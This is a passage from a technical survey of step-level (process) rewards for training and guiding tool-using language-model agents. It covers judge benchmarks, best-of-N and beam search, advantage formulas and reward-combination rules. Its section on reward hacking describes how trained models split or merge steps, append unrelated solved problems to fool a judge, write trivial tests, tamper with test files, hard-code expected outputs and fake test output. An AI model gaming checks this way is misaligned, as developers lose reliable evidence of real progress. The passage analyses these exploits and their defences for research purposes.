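The training data doesn't include GTA or ToolTalk, so these benchmarks test whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Li and colleagues report changes of −20.4%, −13.6% and +21.8% for the three versions, relative to the untrained model's average of 64.9% across the two benchmarks. The base version falls to 51.6% and the CoT version to 56.0%, while the GRPO version rises to 79.0%. Supervised training therefore made the judge worse outside its own tasks, and reinforcement learning made it better. Each version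 is a single trained model, and the two benchmarks have only 204 pairs in total, but gaps of this size are unlikely to be sampling noise.

ToolPRM-GRPO has the highest average, but its lead comes entirely from BFCL. On the other three benchmarks it averages 76.0%, while GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 average about 85%. Those two models do worse than guessing on BFCL, which is odd because both helped to filter the labels. Perhaps many of the BFCL pairs came through the human check, or the models answered differently when the prompt didn't show which action was supposed to be right.

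The pairs may depend on details that models overlook. In one example, the user wants to copy files. The wrong action gives a full path to the copy command, which works only on files in the current folder, so the right action is to change folder first. A judge can learn such rules from training pairs. It could also learn to recognise the style of the model that wrote the corrected actions, which would raise its score without making it better at judging. The high score on GTA suggests that ToolPRM-GRPO learned something more general, since the right actions there come from existing solutions.

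The test seems to predict how much a judge will help an agent. When Li and colleagues used different judges to guide a search among eight candidates on GTA and BFCL, judges that scored higher on the pairs gave larger improvements. Judges that scored below 50% often made the agent perform worse than it did without a judge.

### Choosing one of eight attempts

Fan and colleagues used their judges in a similar test on GAIA, with eight attempts at each task. The simplest method picks the first attempt that the judge labels successful. Another picks the attempt with the highest share of steps labelled +1. A two-stage method keeps the attempts labelled successful, then uses the step labels to choose among them. The table shows the percentage of tasks with a correct final choice, and the last column gives the improvement as a number of tasks.

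| Judge | Outcome only | Share of +1 steps | Two-stage | Gain over outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7 | 47.2 | 43.4 | 3 tasks |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 35.9 | 49.1 | 50.9 | 8 tasks |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 | 1 task |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 56.6 | 54.7 | 64.2 | 4 tasks |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6 | 54.7 | 58.5 | 1 task |

The paper doesn't state the number of tasks, but we can infer it from the percentages. After rounding, every score matches a whole number of tasks out of 53, and no smaller sample fits them all. A sample of 106 would also fit, but only if more than 20 separate scores all happened to be even numbers of tasks. So the best result, a rise from 56.6% to 64.2%, is almost certainly a rise from 30 tasks to 34.

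Four tasks are too few to establish a benefit. Even if the step labels corrected four choices and spoiled none, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. All five judges improved, which is more encouraging, but they judged the same tasks, so their results aren't independent.

The paper is also inconsistent about what the rows mean. One table calls these models generators, meaning that they produced the attempts, but another repeats the two-stage scores for three of them and calls them step evaluators. They must be evaluators, because the paper gives a single figure of 77.4% for how often at least one of the eight attempts was correct, and five generators would have had five such figures. The paper's finding that step labels help "weaker generators" should therefore be read as a finding about weaker evaluators.

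Step labels helped those judges most, but partly because their outcome verdicts were poor. Taking the most common answer among the eight attempts, without a judge, solved 49.1% of tasks. With the two-stage method, only DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode and Gemini beat that by more than one task.

The gain also depends on the label rules. When the judges labelled each step without the error-propagation rule, the two-stage score of DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode fell from 34 tasks to 27, below its score of 30 with outcome verdicts alone. Gemini's score fell from 31 to 28, while that of DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking rose from 26 to 28. These differences are small too, but they are as large as the gains from using step labels.

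### From single labels to whole runs

A judge that is right about 81.6% of steps will often get something wrong in a run. If its errors were independent, the probability of labelling all ten steps of a run correctly would be

$$0.816^{10} \approx 0.13$$

or 13%. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because some runs are much harder to judge than others. Suppose the judge is right about 95% of steps in half of the runs and 68.2% in the other half. The average is still 81.6%, but the judge now labels 31% of ten-step runs without a mistake.

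The error-propagation rule makes the labels in a run depend on each other even more. If a judge misses the agent's first mistake, it will probably also give +1 to the later steps that depend on it. A judge can't label a whole run correctly if it gets the first error wrong, so the share of runs it labels without a mistake can't exceed its first-error accuracy, which is 65.8% for the best judge in *AgentProcessBench*.

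If label errors are concentrated in a few runs, more runs have entirely correct labels than if the same number of errors were spread across many. But if the judge approves the same kind of bad step every time, adding more runs won't cancel the error, just as it wouldn't with a faulty test. Labels with the same overall accuracy can therefore affect training quite differently.

Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Sun and colleagues found that a majority vote among three top judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone.

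*CUARewardBench* combines three judges, two of which are GLM-4.5V with different prompts, and accepts a step label only if all three agree. This leaves more than half of the steps without a label, and about 83% of the accepted labels are right. Individually, the judges are right on 64.0%, 66.9% and 67.9% of steps. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on 3.8% of steps, but they were all wrong on 7.8%.

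## Using step rewards in training and in search

Developers use step scores in search and in training. In search, they leave the agent's model unchanged and use the scores to choose among several actions or finished runs. In training, the scores change the advantage of each step, and so change the model. Search works as long as the best candidate scores highest, so a judge that scores every candidate 0.2 too high doesn't affect the choice. Training also uses the size of the scores, and it keeps changing the model, which may start to produce steps unlike those the judge learned from.

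### Choosing actions and finished runs

*Best-of-N* search runs the agent $N$ times on a task and keeps the run with the highest score. A PRM scores each step, so the developer needs a rule for combining a run's step scores into one number. In mathematics the usual rule is to take the minimum, because one wrong step normally spoils a solution. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used a close approximation of the minimum to pick one of 1,024 solutions to each problem in the MATH dataset. Their PRM picked a correct solution for 62.6% of the problems, while a majority vote was right on 57.4% and a single attempt on 42.4%.

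The gains are less certain for tool-using agents. In Fan and colleagues' test with eight attempts per task, step labels helped agents solve one to eight more tasks, out of what appears to be a total of 53. Best-of-N also requires that discarded runs have no lasting effects, which is true of editing copies of a repository but not of booking flights.

*Step-level beam search* chooses between partial attempts as the agent works. Suppose the bug-repair agent keeps two partial attempts and proposes three next actions for each. The system carries out the six actions in six copies of the project, the PRM scores the results, and the agent continues the two highest-scoring attempts. The scores need to estimate the chance of success from each state. Scores for correctness alone work badly because a correct but useless folder listing can score as high as a correct edit.

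An agent using a beam of one can propose several actions and carry out only the highest-scoring one. Choudhury, Dihan, and Kwok and colleagues tested this version. It needs no copies of the environment, but the PRM has to score each action without the tool's output.

Adding candidates can make the choice worse, because the highest score often belongs to a candidate that the scorer overrates. Suppose the candidates are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest of eight scores will be about 0.14 too high, and the highest of 32 about 0.21 too high. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem with models that score whole coding runs. Scorers trained on fewer than 5,000 runs sometimes made worse choices as the number of candidates rose, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally made better ones.

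### Changing the advantage of a step

A common way to train with step scores is to add a step term to the outcome advantage:

$$A_t = A^{\text{out}} + w\,\frac{G_t - \mathrm{mean}_S(G)}{\mathrm{std}_S(G)}$$

The developer has to choose the credit $G_t$ for step $t$, the set $S$ of steps that training compares it with, and the weight $w$ of the step term.

The weight $w$ determines whether the step score or the outcome has more influence when they disagree. In the bug-repair example with one success in four attempts, each failed attempt has an outcome advantage of −0.58. If a step in a failed attempt scores one standard deviation above the mean of its comparison set, its total advantage is $-0.58 + w$, so training encourages it only if $w$ exceeds 0.58. A large weight lets the agent learn from good steps in failed attempts, but it also lets errors in the step scores override the outcome.

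Some methods use step scores without assigning credit to individual steps. *AdaReasoner* (2026), which trains a model to use tools on visual tasks, scores every tool call from 0 to 4 and averages the scores over the run. The total reward is a weighted sum of this average and the reward for the final answer. Since this is one number for the whole run, GRPO's usual formula would give every step the same advantage. The scores can still help to distinguish runs with the same outcome.

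The comparison set determines what counts as a better-than-average step.

| Steps compared | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Steps taken from the same state | Few states recur in software or conversation |
| Steps in the same stage of the work | Something has to assign each step to a stage |
| Steps with the same number in different attempts | Step 3 may be a search in one attempt and an edit in another |
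| All steps in one run | Some steps get a negative score even if all are good |
| All steps in a training batch | Steps on easy tasks look better than steps on hard ones |

GiGPO uses the first option, and Wang and colleagues use the second. The fourth can be especially misleading. For example, if a run's three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the last step gets a step term of $-1.41w$ even though the judge gave it a high score.

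Dividing by the standard deviation causes a similar problem in any of these sets. If four steps score 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31, the last gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same values GRPO assigns to one success and three failures. A difference of 0.01, which may be only noise in the judge's scores, moves the policy as much as the difference between solving the task and failing it.

Step scores are useful when all attempts in a group have the same outcome, since the outcome advantage is then zero. *RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) makes such groups less likely without scoring steps. It first trains the model on good and bad runs, marking each run's quality in its prompt. During reinforcement learning, it uses different markers within the same group so that the attempts, and therefore their rewards, vary more.

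The credit $G_t$ can cover the step's own reward alone or include the rewards that follow it:

$$G_t = \sum_{u \ge t} \gamma^{\,u-t}\, r_u$$

With a discount $\gamma$ of 0, reading file A gets no credit for the edit that it made possible. With a discount of 1, and with step rewards that are changes in a potential $\Phi$, the sum reduces to

$$G_t = \Phi_{\text{end}} - \Phi_{t-1}$$

Actions taken from the same state have the same prior progress, $\Phi_{t-1}$, so training would compare them only by how their runs ended. The step rewards would still help training compare steps from different states, because they subtract this prior progress. But they would no longer distinguish a good action from a bad one that later steps repaired.

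Most methods fall somewhere in between. SWE-MILE's backward credit, for example, adds only a fifth of the discounted later rewards. The right discount depends on the length of the task. A discount of 0.9 keeps 59% of a reward that comes five steps later, but 12% of one that comes 20 steps later.

### Adding scores or taking the minimum

Summing step scores can favour long runs over good ones. For example, a run with ten mediocre steps that each score 0.4 totals 4.0, which beats the 2.7 total of a run with three good steps that each score 0.9.

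| Rule | Ten steps at 0.4 | Three steps at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Sum after subtracting 0.5 from each score | −1.0 | 1.2 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Subtracting 0.5 from each step's score fixes this case but not the general problem. Ten steps at 0.65 would then total 1.5 and again beat the three good ones.

Cheng and colleagues propose using the minimum in training as well as in search. If the lowest-scoring step in a solution is step $w$, the return for step $t$ is

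$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

In practice, they multiply each reward by a weight that is largest for the lowest rewards, then sum as usual:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

With $T = 0.1$, the value the paper uses in training, three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.001, 0.002 and 0.199. Their sum is close to the lowest original score, 0.2, and ten extra steps at 0.9 would raise it by less than 0.01.

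In tests on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on the sum of step rewards collapsed after 25 updates. By the 80th update, the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Training on the minimum step reward raised the average to 49.3% when the PRM was the only source of reward, compared with 48.3% for training only on rewards for correct answers. On one of the benchmarks, runs that used the minimum matched the accuracy of outcome training in about 30% as many updates. Using the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. When the PRM was the only source of reward, hacking began at update 270.

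Combining the PRM with correct answers for a tenth of the problems gave the best result, 53.3%. That is 5.0 points above outcome training, but 4.5 of those points come from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the rise amounts to nine problems. The corresponding gains for two other base models were 3.8 and 2.7 points, so a modest benefit is plausible. All these scores come from each run's best checkpoint.

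The minimum suits mathematics better than tool use. If the bug-repair agent deletes a needed line and later restores it, the deletion can remain the lowest-scoring step, and the restoration gets a return of 0 because it comes afterwards. The minimum also makes long runs vulnerable to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly gives a very low score to 5% of good steps, 40% of ten-step runs and 96% of 64-step runs will contain at least one such error.

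Using the minimum also penalizes good steps that come before the bad one. In the failed bug repair, the typo in B at step 5 has the lowest score, so steps 1 to 5 all receive the same low return. Cheng and colleagues justify this by arguing that the earlier steps led to the worst one. That makes sense for a chain of reasoning, but the correct edit to A didn't cause the typo.

### Tying step scores to the outcome with ReNorm

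Xu and colleagues keep the sum but make the outcome decide the sign of every step reward. Their rule, ReNorm, subtracts the average from both the step score $\hat r_t$ and the outcome reward $R$, then adds the results. They assume that both averages are one half, which gives

$$r_t = \hat r_t + R - 1$$

Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 or 1. A step with a score of 0.9 gets +0.9 in a successful run and −0.1 in a failed one, while a step with a score of 0.2 gets +0.2 or −0.8. An agent can't get positive step rewards from a run that gives the wrong answer, even if the judge scores its searches highly.

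Training can still reinforce good steps in failed runs. Xu and colleagues train with PPO, an algorithm that compares the actual reward with a second network's prediction of the reward still to come. If a step receives −0.1 where the network predicted −0.5, and the rest of the run goes as predicted, the step has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely.

Xu and colleagues compared ReNorm with three other ways of combining the same judge's scores with the outcome. The table shows a 3-billion-parameter model's average percentage of exact answers on three sets of search questions.

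| Method | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| Raw step scores with no normalisation | 38.4 |
| Outcome reward only (Search-R1) | 42.9 |
| Step scores scaled to a fixed total per run | 43.6 |
| Sum of step scores added to the final reward | 44.6 |
| ReNorm | 49.1 |

Depending on the rule, the result ranges from 4.5 points below outcome training to 6.2 points above it. The paper doesn't report the spread across training runs, so the order of the two middle rules could easily change if the runs were repeated.

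ReNorm doesn't remove the bias towards long runs. In a successful run, every extra step with a score above 0 adds reward, so without discounting, ten steps that each score 0.4 still earn more than three that each score 0.9. The problem didn't appear in these experiments, where the agent settled on a single search per question, but it could appear in tasks that take dozens of steps.

### When a good selector is a bad reward

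A scorer that works well in search can fail in training. Shum and colleagues showed this with verifiers that score whole coding runs rather than single steps. Each verifier is a language model that reads the run and the final code change, without running any tests, and answers YES or NO. The run's score is calculated from the probabilities of the two answers.

Two early versions, A and B, raised the share of solved issues on SWE-bench Verified by 4.7 and 4.5 points when used for best-of-32 selection. With A as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent improved steadily, but training with B became unstable and collapsed.

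Best-of-32 selection tests only whether the top-scoring run is a success. A verifier could give one successful run 0.99 and the other 31 random lower scores, and it would still select a successful run every time. In training, however, those random scores would also be used as rewards. Shum and colleagues therefore measured two further properties.

The first is *AUC*, the measure Oh and colleagues used. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so it is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ordering. The AUCs for A and B differed by 0.095.

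The second is *calibration*, which is how closely the scores match actual success rates. The researchers sorted the runs into ten bins by score and computed the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{success rate}_m - \text{average score}_m\,\bigr|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of runs in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose half the runs score about 0.9 but only 60% of them succeed, and the other half score about 0.2 and 20% succeed. The error is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.15. Verifier A's error was about a third of B's.

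Both properties are worth checking, but the experiment doesn't show that they caused the collapse, because the verifiers also had different training data. A was trained on runs by several models on several collections of tasks, with two successes for every failure. B was trained only on Claude's runs on one collection, with four failures for every success. The policy was a Qwen model, so B may have been worse at judging that model's runs.

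Shum and colleagues base their argument for calibration on a training rule that uses the raw scores, but they trained with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that compares attempts at the same task. An error that raises all the scores for one task equally cancels out in that comparison. AUC pooled across tasks can instead miss errors that do affect training, because a verifier can get a high AUC by recognising easy tasks even if it can't rank attempts at any one of them. Measuring AUC separately for each task would be closer to how training uses the scores.

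The final verifier, SWE-RM, was trained on about 100,000 runs. Best-of-32 selection with it raised Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. Part of this gain depends on the verifier's ability to process long runs. A version limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the runs, and selection with it reached 67.4%.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers added the verifier's score $s$ to a reward from tests:

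$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ s & \text{if they fail} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent doesn't finish} \end{cases}$$

A run that passes the tests therefore never gets a lower reward than one that fails them, but the verifier can rank runs with the same test result. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved after training with each reward.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
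|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 51.8 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 30.0 |
| Tests and SWE-RM | 54.8 | 22.4 | 35.7 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | | 20.4 | 33.0 | 31.3 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier only | | 12.0 | 21.0 | 15.0 |

The 3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is 15 of 500 issues, with one attempt at each, so on its own it could be chance. Similar gains on the other benchmarks make it more credible, but they come from the same trained models, so we can't tell from them how much a second training run would differ. The last row is a less useful comparison because that verifier had only 5,000 training examples, which made it worse in several ways.

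SWE-bench Verified has also become a weaker test of strong agents. Wang and colleagues describe it as approaching saturation for models with 27 billion parameters, and they measured 83.0% for Qwen-3.8-27B before their own training. The comparison is still meaningful because scores around 52% to 55% are far from saturation, but it gives little evidence about whether SWE-RM's scores would help an agent that already solves most of the issues.

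### The evidence against step rewards

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that learned largely from rewards for correct final answers. As Cheng and colleagues note, DeepSeek's report listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. According to the report, steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and it is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. A learned PRM also invites reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra compute and complicates the training process. DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding search.

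The first reason, that steps are hard to define, matters less for tool-using agents because each tool call marks a step. The second, that steps are hard to check, is less of a problem in software, where tests can help. The third, reward hacking, has held up better, since Cheng and colleagues saw it in their experiment at update 270.

Research on step rewards has grown a lot since then, but large-scale training seems to have changed less. Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the methods behind GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 as relying mainly on outcome rewards. Developers may have tested step rewards and found too little benefit to justify using them, or they may have kept to a simpler method that already worked.

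Wang and colleagues also argue that rewards for single tool calls can impair training. They cite *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, in which Modecrua and colleagues trained customer-service agents on airline tasks. The first set of rewards compared each tool call with a reference solution:

- 1.0 for an exact match and 0.5 to 0.99 for a partial one
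- 0.3 for a call that only looked something up
- 0.1 for any other call that changed the database
- 0 for a message to the user
- −0.1 for an error and −0.2 for a repeated call

Training used MT-GRPO, a variant of GRPO that compares rewards at the same turn number across four attempts and adds each turn's result to the results of later turns. After training, the agents attempted each of 50 test tasks four times. The table shows the results for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

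| Training | Updates | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.0 |
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 480 | 54.0 |
| MT-GRPO, outcome reward only | 60 | 68.0 |
| MT-GRPO, first tool-call rewards | 187 | 54.0 |
| Revised tool-call rewards | | 69.5 |

The evidence that tool-call rewards do harm is the 14-point gap between the third and fourth rows, but the two runs also used different learning rates. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the gap to that difference, which leaves only about four points for the rewards, and they don't show how they arrived at the split. One run also stopped at 60 updates while the other continued to 187. A smaller model trained on outcome rewards declined sharply after about 70 updates, so part of the gap could come from the difference in length.

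Outcome rewards alone produced both 68.0% and 54.0% in this table. With no repeated training runs, the results can't show which reward is better.

The researchers' analysis of the rewards is more useful. They compared how often each kind of call appeared in successful and failed attempts. Exact matches were far more common in successes, but lookups appeared equally often in both (50.1% and 50.0%), so the 0.3 reward for lookups encouraged calls that were unrelated to success. The revised version gives lookups 0 and penalises database changes that match nothing in the reference solution. It also compares arguments more carefully, which removed 23.5% of the false matches. Developers can run the same frequency check on recorded attempts before training. However, the final gain over outcome rewards was 1.5 points, or three conversations out of 200.

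The check can't show whether lookups are necessary. Agents look things up in almost every attempt, so the presence of a lookup can't predict success even if every successful attempt needs one. Giving all lookups a reward of 0 avoids encouraging pointless ones, but it also gives the agent no step-level signal about which lookups it needs.

Xu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that step rewards can hurt performance, because they ran every method under the same settings. Their larger search agent did worse with untrained judges than with outcome rewards alone. It did better with the trained judge, which suggests that the problem was poor step scores more than step rewards themselves.

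### What a fair comparison needs

To measure what step rewards contribute, a developer should train two agents, one with step rewards and one without, using the same starting model, tasks and training algorithm. The developer should tune the learning rate separately for each agent, with equal effort, because a rate that suits one may not suit the other.

The two agents also need equal compute, including the compute used to label steps. If a judge doubles the compute per attempt, the outcome-trained agent should get twice as many attempts. This matters because extra attempts reduce the noise in GRPO's advantages, which step rewards are also meant to do.

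Several training runs of each kind are necessary because results vary with the random seed. If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

If $\sigma$ is 2 points, which is typical of the ALFWorld and WebShop results, a gain measured from one run of each kind has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a 3-point gain is barely larger than the noise. With four runs of each kind, the standard error falls to 1.4 points, and a 3-point gain is about twice that.

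Finally, the test tasks have to be separate from those used for training and for choosing the checkpoint. Reporting each run's best checkpoint on the test set inflates both scores, and inflates them unequally if one run's scores fluctuate more or it has more checkpoints to choose from.

Zhang's survey includes an audit of how 42 papers on credit assignment report their experiments. It records the baseline, ablations, extra compute and uncertainty, as well as whether the methods had equal budgets and whether runs could be replayed. The papers are not a random sample, so the audit can't show how common good practice is in the field. Zhang also proposes a standard reporting card, which includes an ablation of the credit method with the model, data, optimiser and number of trajectories held equal.

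Among the experiments with tool-using agents described so far, repeated training runs are most common on small simulated tasks. The studies of GiGPO, iStar and TRCA each averaged three training runs on ALFWorld, WebShop or both. In software, where training costs far more, SWE-MILE and SWE-RM each report one result per reward. SWE-MILE gained 4.4 points and SWE-RM gained 3.0 over the closest comparison without the extra scores. If training runs in software vary by 2 points as well, neither gain reaches twice its standard error.

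## How agents exploit step rewards

An agent can learn to earn higher step rewards without getting better at the task, which is called *reward hacking*. The agent may change the number of steps it takes, mislead the judge, tamper with the tests, or repeat a loop of actions to collect rewards for progress. The common sign in training logs is that the reward keeps rising while success on separate tasks stalls or falls. To see this, the developer needs a measure of success that is not used to compute the reward.

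### Splitting and merging steps

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, describe three exploits that appeared when they trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Their PRM labelled each step of a solution correct or incorrect, then gave a verdict $y$ on the whole solution, which was 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. One reward rule combined the verdict with the share of correct steps:

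$$r = 0.6\,y + 0.4\,\frac{k}{n}$$

where the PRM labels $k$ of the $n$ steps correct. Suppose a four-step solution has one bad step and a wrong answer. It earns 0.4 × 3/4, or 0.30. If the model splits each of the three good steps into ten trivial ones, 30 of the 31 steps are correct and the reward rises to 0.39, though the answer is still wrong.

The model learned to do this. Its reward and its average number of steps rose together. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps after 80 updates to 39 after 270, with simple additions spread over several steps. This rule gave the lowest accuracy of the four the researchers compared.

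Another rule had the opposite effect. It gave each of a solution's $K$ steps a reward of $+1/K$ or $-1/K$, then standardised these rewards across all steps of all solutions to the problem. The step part of each step's advantage was the sum of the standardised rewards from that step to the end. Suppose two solutions are entirely correct, one with ten steps rewarded 0.1 each and the other with a single step rewarded 1.0. After standardising, the single step gets +3.16 and each of the ten gets −0.32, so the first step of the longer solution gets a total of −3.16. Training therefore pushes the model towards the single-step solution.

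During training, the model started writing whole solutions as one step. The PRM still tried to divide the text, but it usually labelled the first part correct, which was enough for a positive advantage. The average step count reveals both exploits, since it falls to one when the model merges steps and rises steadily when it splits them.

The merging and a second case of splitting both appeared when training had no penalty on the number of steps. The splitting occurred under a rule that kept a step's advantage only if its label agreed with the verdict on the solution. As solutions grew longer, the PRM found few of their errors, so the rule filtered out very little. But the same rule also produced the highest accuracy in the comparison, 44.0% on three benchmarks against 41.1% for the verdict alone, so the step labels were useful once the step count was under control.

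A tool-using agent has less freedom to choose where a step begins, but it can still read a file in ten pieces or chain ten commands in one call. In SWE-MILE, Cui and colleagues guard against one form of padding, which is continuing after the tests pass. If an attempt passes the tests but reaches the turn limit, its outcome reward is the share of turns it had used when all the tests first passed. An agent that finishes the repair at turn 50 but continues to the limit of 200 therefore earns 0.25 instead of 1. A penalty on every step would be riskier for agents, since it would also discourage the searches and file reads that a hard task requires.

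### Misleading the judge

In the remaining exploit in ScalePRM, the model attempted the given problem, then appended an unrelated problem that it could solve, along with the solution. The PRM judged the appended problem and approved the solution. With two versions of the PRM, the training reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. A verifier that judged only the final answer worked until about update 400, then failed just as suddenly.

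Rahman and colleagues stopped this with a format check. A solution earned a reward only if it contained exactly one marked answer and one boxed result, with no text after the answer. With this check and a PRM that explained its labels, the model averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when trained on known correct answers. The check blocks one specific trick, so it doesn't protect against others.

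The researchers also tried training without a PRM, rewarding the model for agreeing with the most common of its own 16 answers. Training collapsed after 150 updates, when the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. A developer could have predicted this by counting the different answers to each problem.

These cases all come from mathematics, but tool-using agents mislead judges too. The coding agent in *Lean4AgenticRL* did so by repeating harmless commands, which showed up in the logs, and penalizing them helped. An agent can also mislead a judge in a way that a mathematics model can't, by producing text that looks like an observation. For example, the bug-repair agent could run a command that prints "104 tests passed", and a judge that reads only the transcript might mistake this for a test result. It is safer to give the judge test results directly from the system that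 ran the tests.

A measure's accuracy on a fixed sample is a poor guide to whether an agent will exploit it. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges to write critiques and rewarded them for matching critiques written by people. They considered measuring the match by recall, the share of the human's points that the critique covers, or by F1, which also takes into account how many of the critique's own points match. With the scoring model they chose, both measures were 85.7% accurate on 49 hand-labelled examples. They used F1 because recall tends to cause reward hacking. Presumably, a critique can cover more of the human's points just by making more points.

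### Tampering with tests

Tests are harder to game than a judge, but an agent that can influence the tests can make them easier to pass. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a small environment where a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first writes ten tests for a programming task, then writes code to pass them. An AI judge rewards the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the task well. The code earns a reward based on the share of these tests it passes.

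With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too simple. For example, some sets of tests all had the same expected output, so a program could pass them by always returning that output. The measured reward rose, but the code did badly on high-quality tests that weren't used in training. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate how often it occurs.

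Most training on software tasks uses existing tests, which the agent may try to change. Cui and colleagues protect the test files and the project's version history. Their system compares the files before and after every tool call, so it also detects changes the agent makes through shell commands. It rejects and reverses any forbidden change and subtracts 0.25 from the step's advantage. The number of rejected changes directly measures how often the agent tried to tamper with the protected files.

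Even when the test files are protected, the agent can write code that works only for the tests. If the bug-repair agent knows the inputs in the four target tests, it can edit A to return the expected output for exactly those inputs. The test potential then rises as much as it would for a real repair. For whole repositories, Cui and colleagues use a prompt that instructs the agent not to hard-code answers, but the agent can ignore that instruction. Separate tests with different inputs can detect hard-coded answers, as long as the agent never sees those tests and the reward doesn't depend on them.

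### Collecting rewards for progress

A reward for progress invites loops if going backwards costs nothing. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell recall a simulated cyclist that earned rewards for moving towards its destination but lost none for moving away. It learned to ride in small circles near the start. Their theorem describes extra rewards that avoid this problem. Let the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ be

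$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ is a potential and $\gamma$ is the discount used in training. Over an attempt with $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because all the potentials in between cancel. If the final potential is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and this is the same whatever the agent does. The extra reward therefore can't change which policy is best. The theorem has a converse as well. For an extra reward of any other form, there is some task in which it does change the best policy.

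The guarantee holds only if the potential depends solely on the state, which for an agent must include what it has read so far. Training must also credit each action with the full discounted sum of later rewards, using the same $\gamma$, and the potential must be zero at the end of every attempt. Even then, the theorem concerns the best possible policy, and real training produces a policy well short of that.

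SWE-MILE is inspired by this theorem, and Cui and colleagues claim that potential differences "naturally prevent reward hacking", such as breaking working code in order to repair it. With plain differences, breaking and then repairing the code earns nothing overall. But SWE-MILE also gives each step backward credit, which is a fifth of each later reward, discounted by 0.9 per step, so the breaking step recovers part of its loss from the repair. In the table, $x$ is the amount by which the break lowers the potential.

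| Rule | Breaking step | Repairing step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain differences | $-x$ | $+x$ | 0 |
| Backward credit, repair one step later | $-0.82x$ | $+x$ | $+0.18x$ |
| Backward credit, repair ten steps later | $-0.93x$ | $+x$ | $+0.07x$ |

The pair of steps no longer sums to zero, but this matters little, because training adjusts each step by its own credit, and the breaking step's credit is negative however soon the repair comes. Breaking 5 of the 100 other tests in the bug repair loses 0.025, so an immediate repair leaves a surplus of 0.0045, which is tiny compared with an outcome advantage of +1 or −0.33. The steps before the break offset most of this surplus, because each loses slightly more from the break than it gains from the repair. If 20 steps precede the break, only about $0.02x$ remains over the whole attempt.

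The caps that SWE-MILE uses when an agent writes a whole repository are a bigger weakness. In the earlier example, where the agent breaks 30 tests at once and repairs them three at a time, it loses 0.6 and then earns 3.0. Backward credit returns 0.35 of that 3.0 to the breaking step, which ends up at −0.25. However many tests the agent repairs afterwards, the breaking step can recover at most 0.54 of the 0.6, so the weak backward credit protects against the loophole that the caps create. If training passed back the full sum of later rewards, the breaking step would earn +2.4, and the agent would learn to break tests.

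The theorem's guarantee doesn't carry over to SWE-MILE, because the method passes back only part of the later rewards and its final potential isn't zero. To see the effect of the final potential alone, suppose training maximised the sum of the outcome reward and the step rewards. The agent has read both files and can choose between two edits. A safe edit always makes three of the four target tests pass but never solves the task. A risky edit solves the task 10% of the time and otherwise changes nothing.

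| Edit | Outcome reward | Final potential | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Risky, succeeds (10%) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Risky, fails (90%) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

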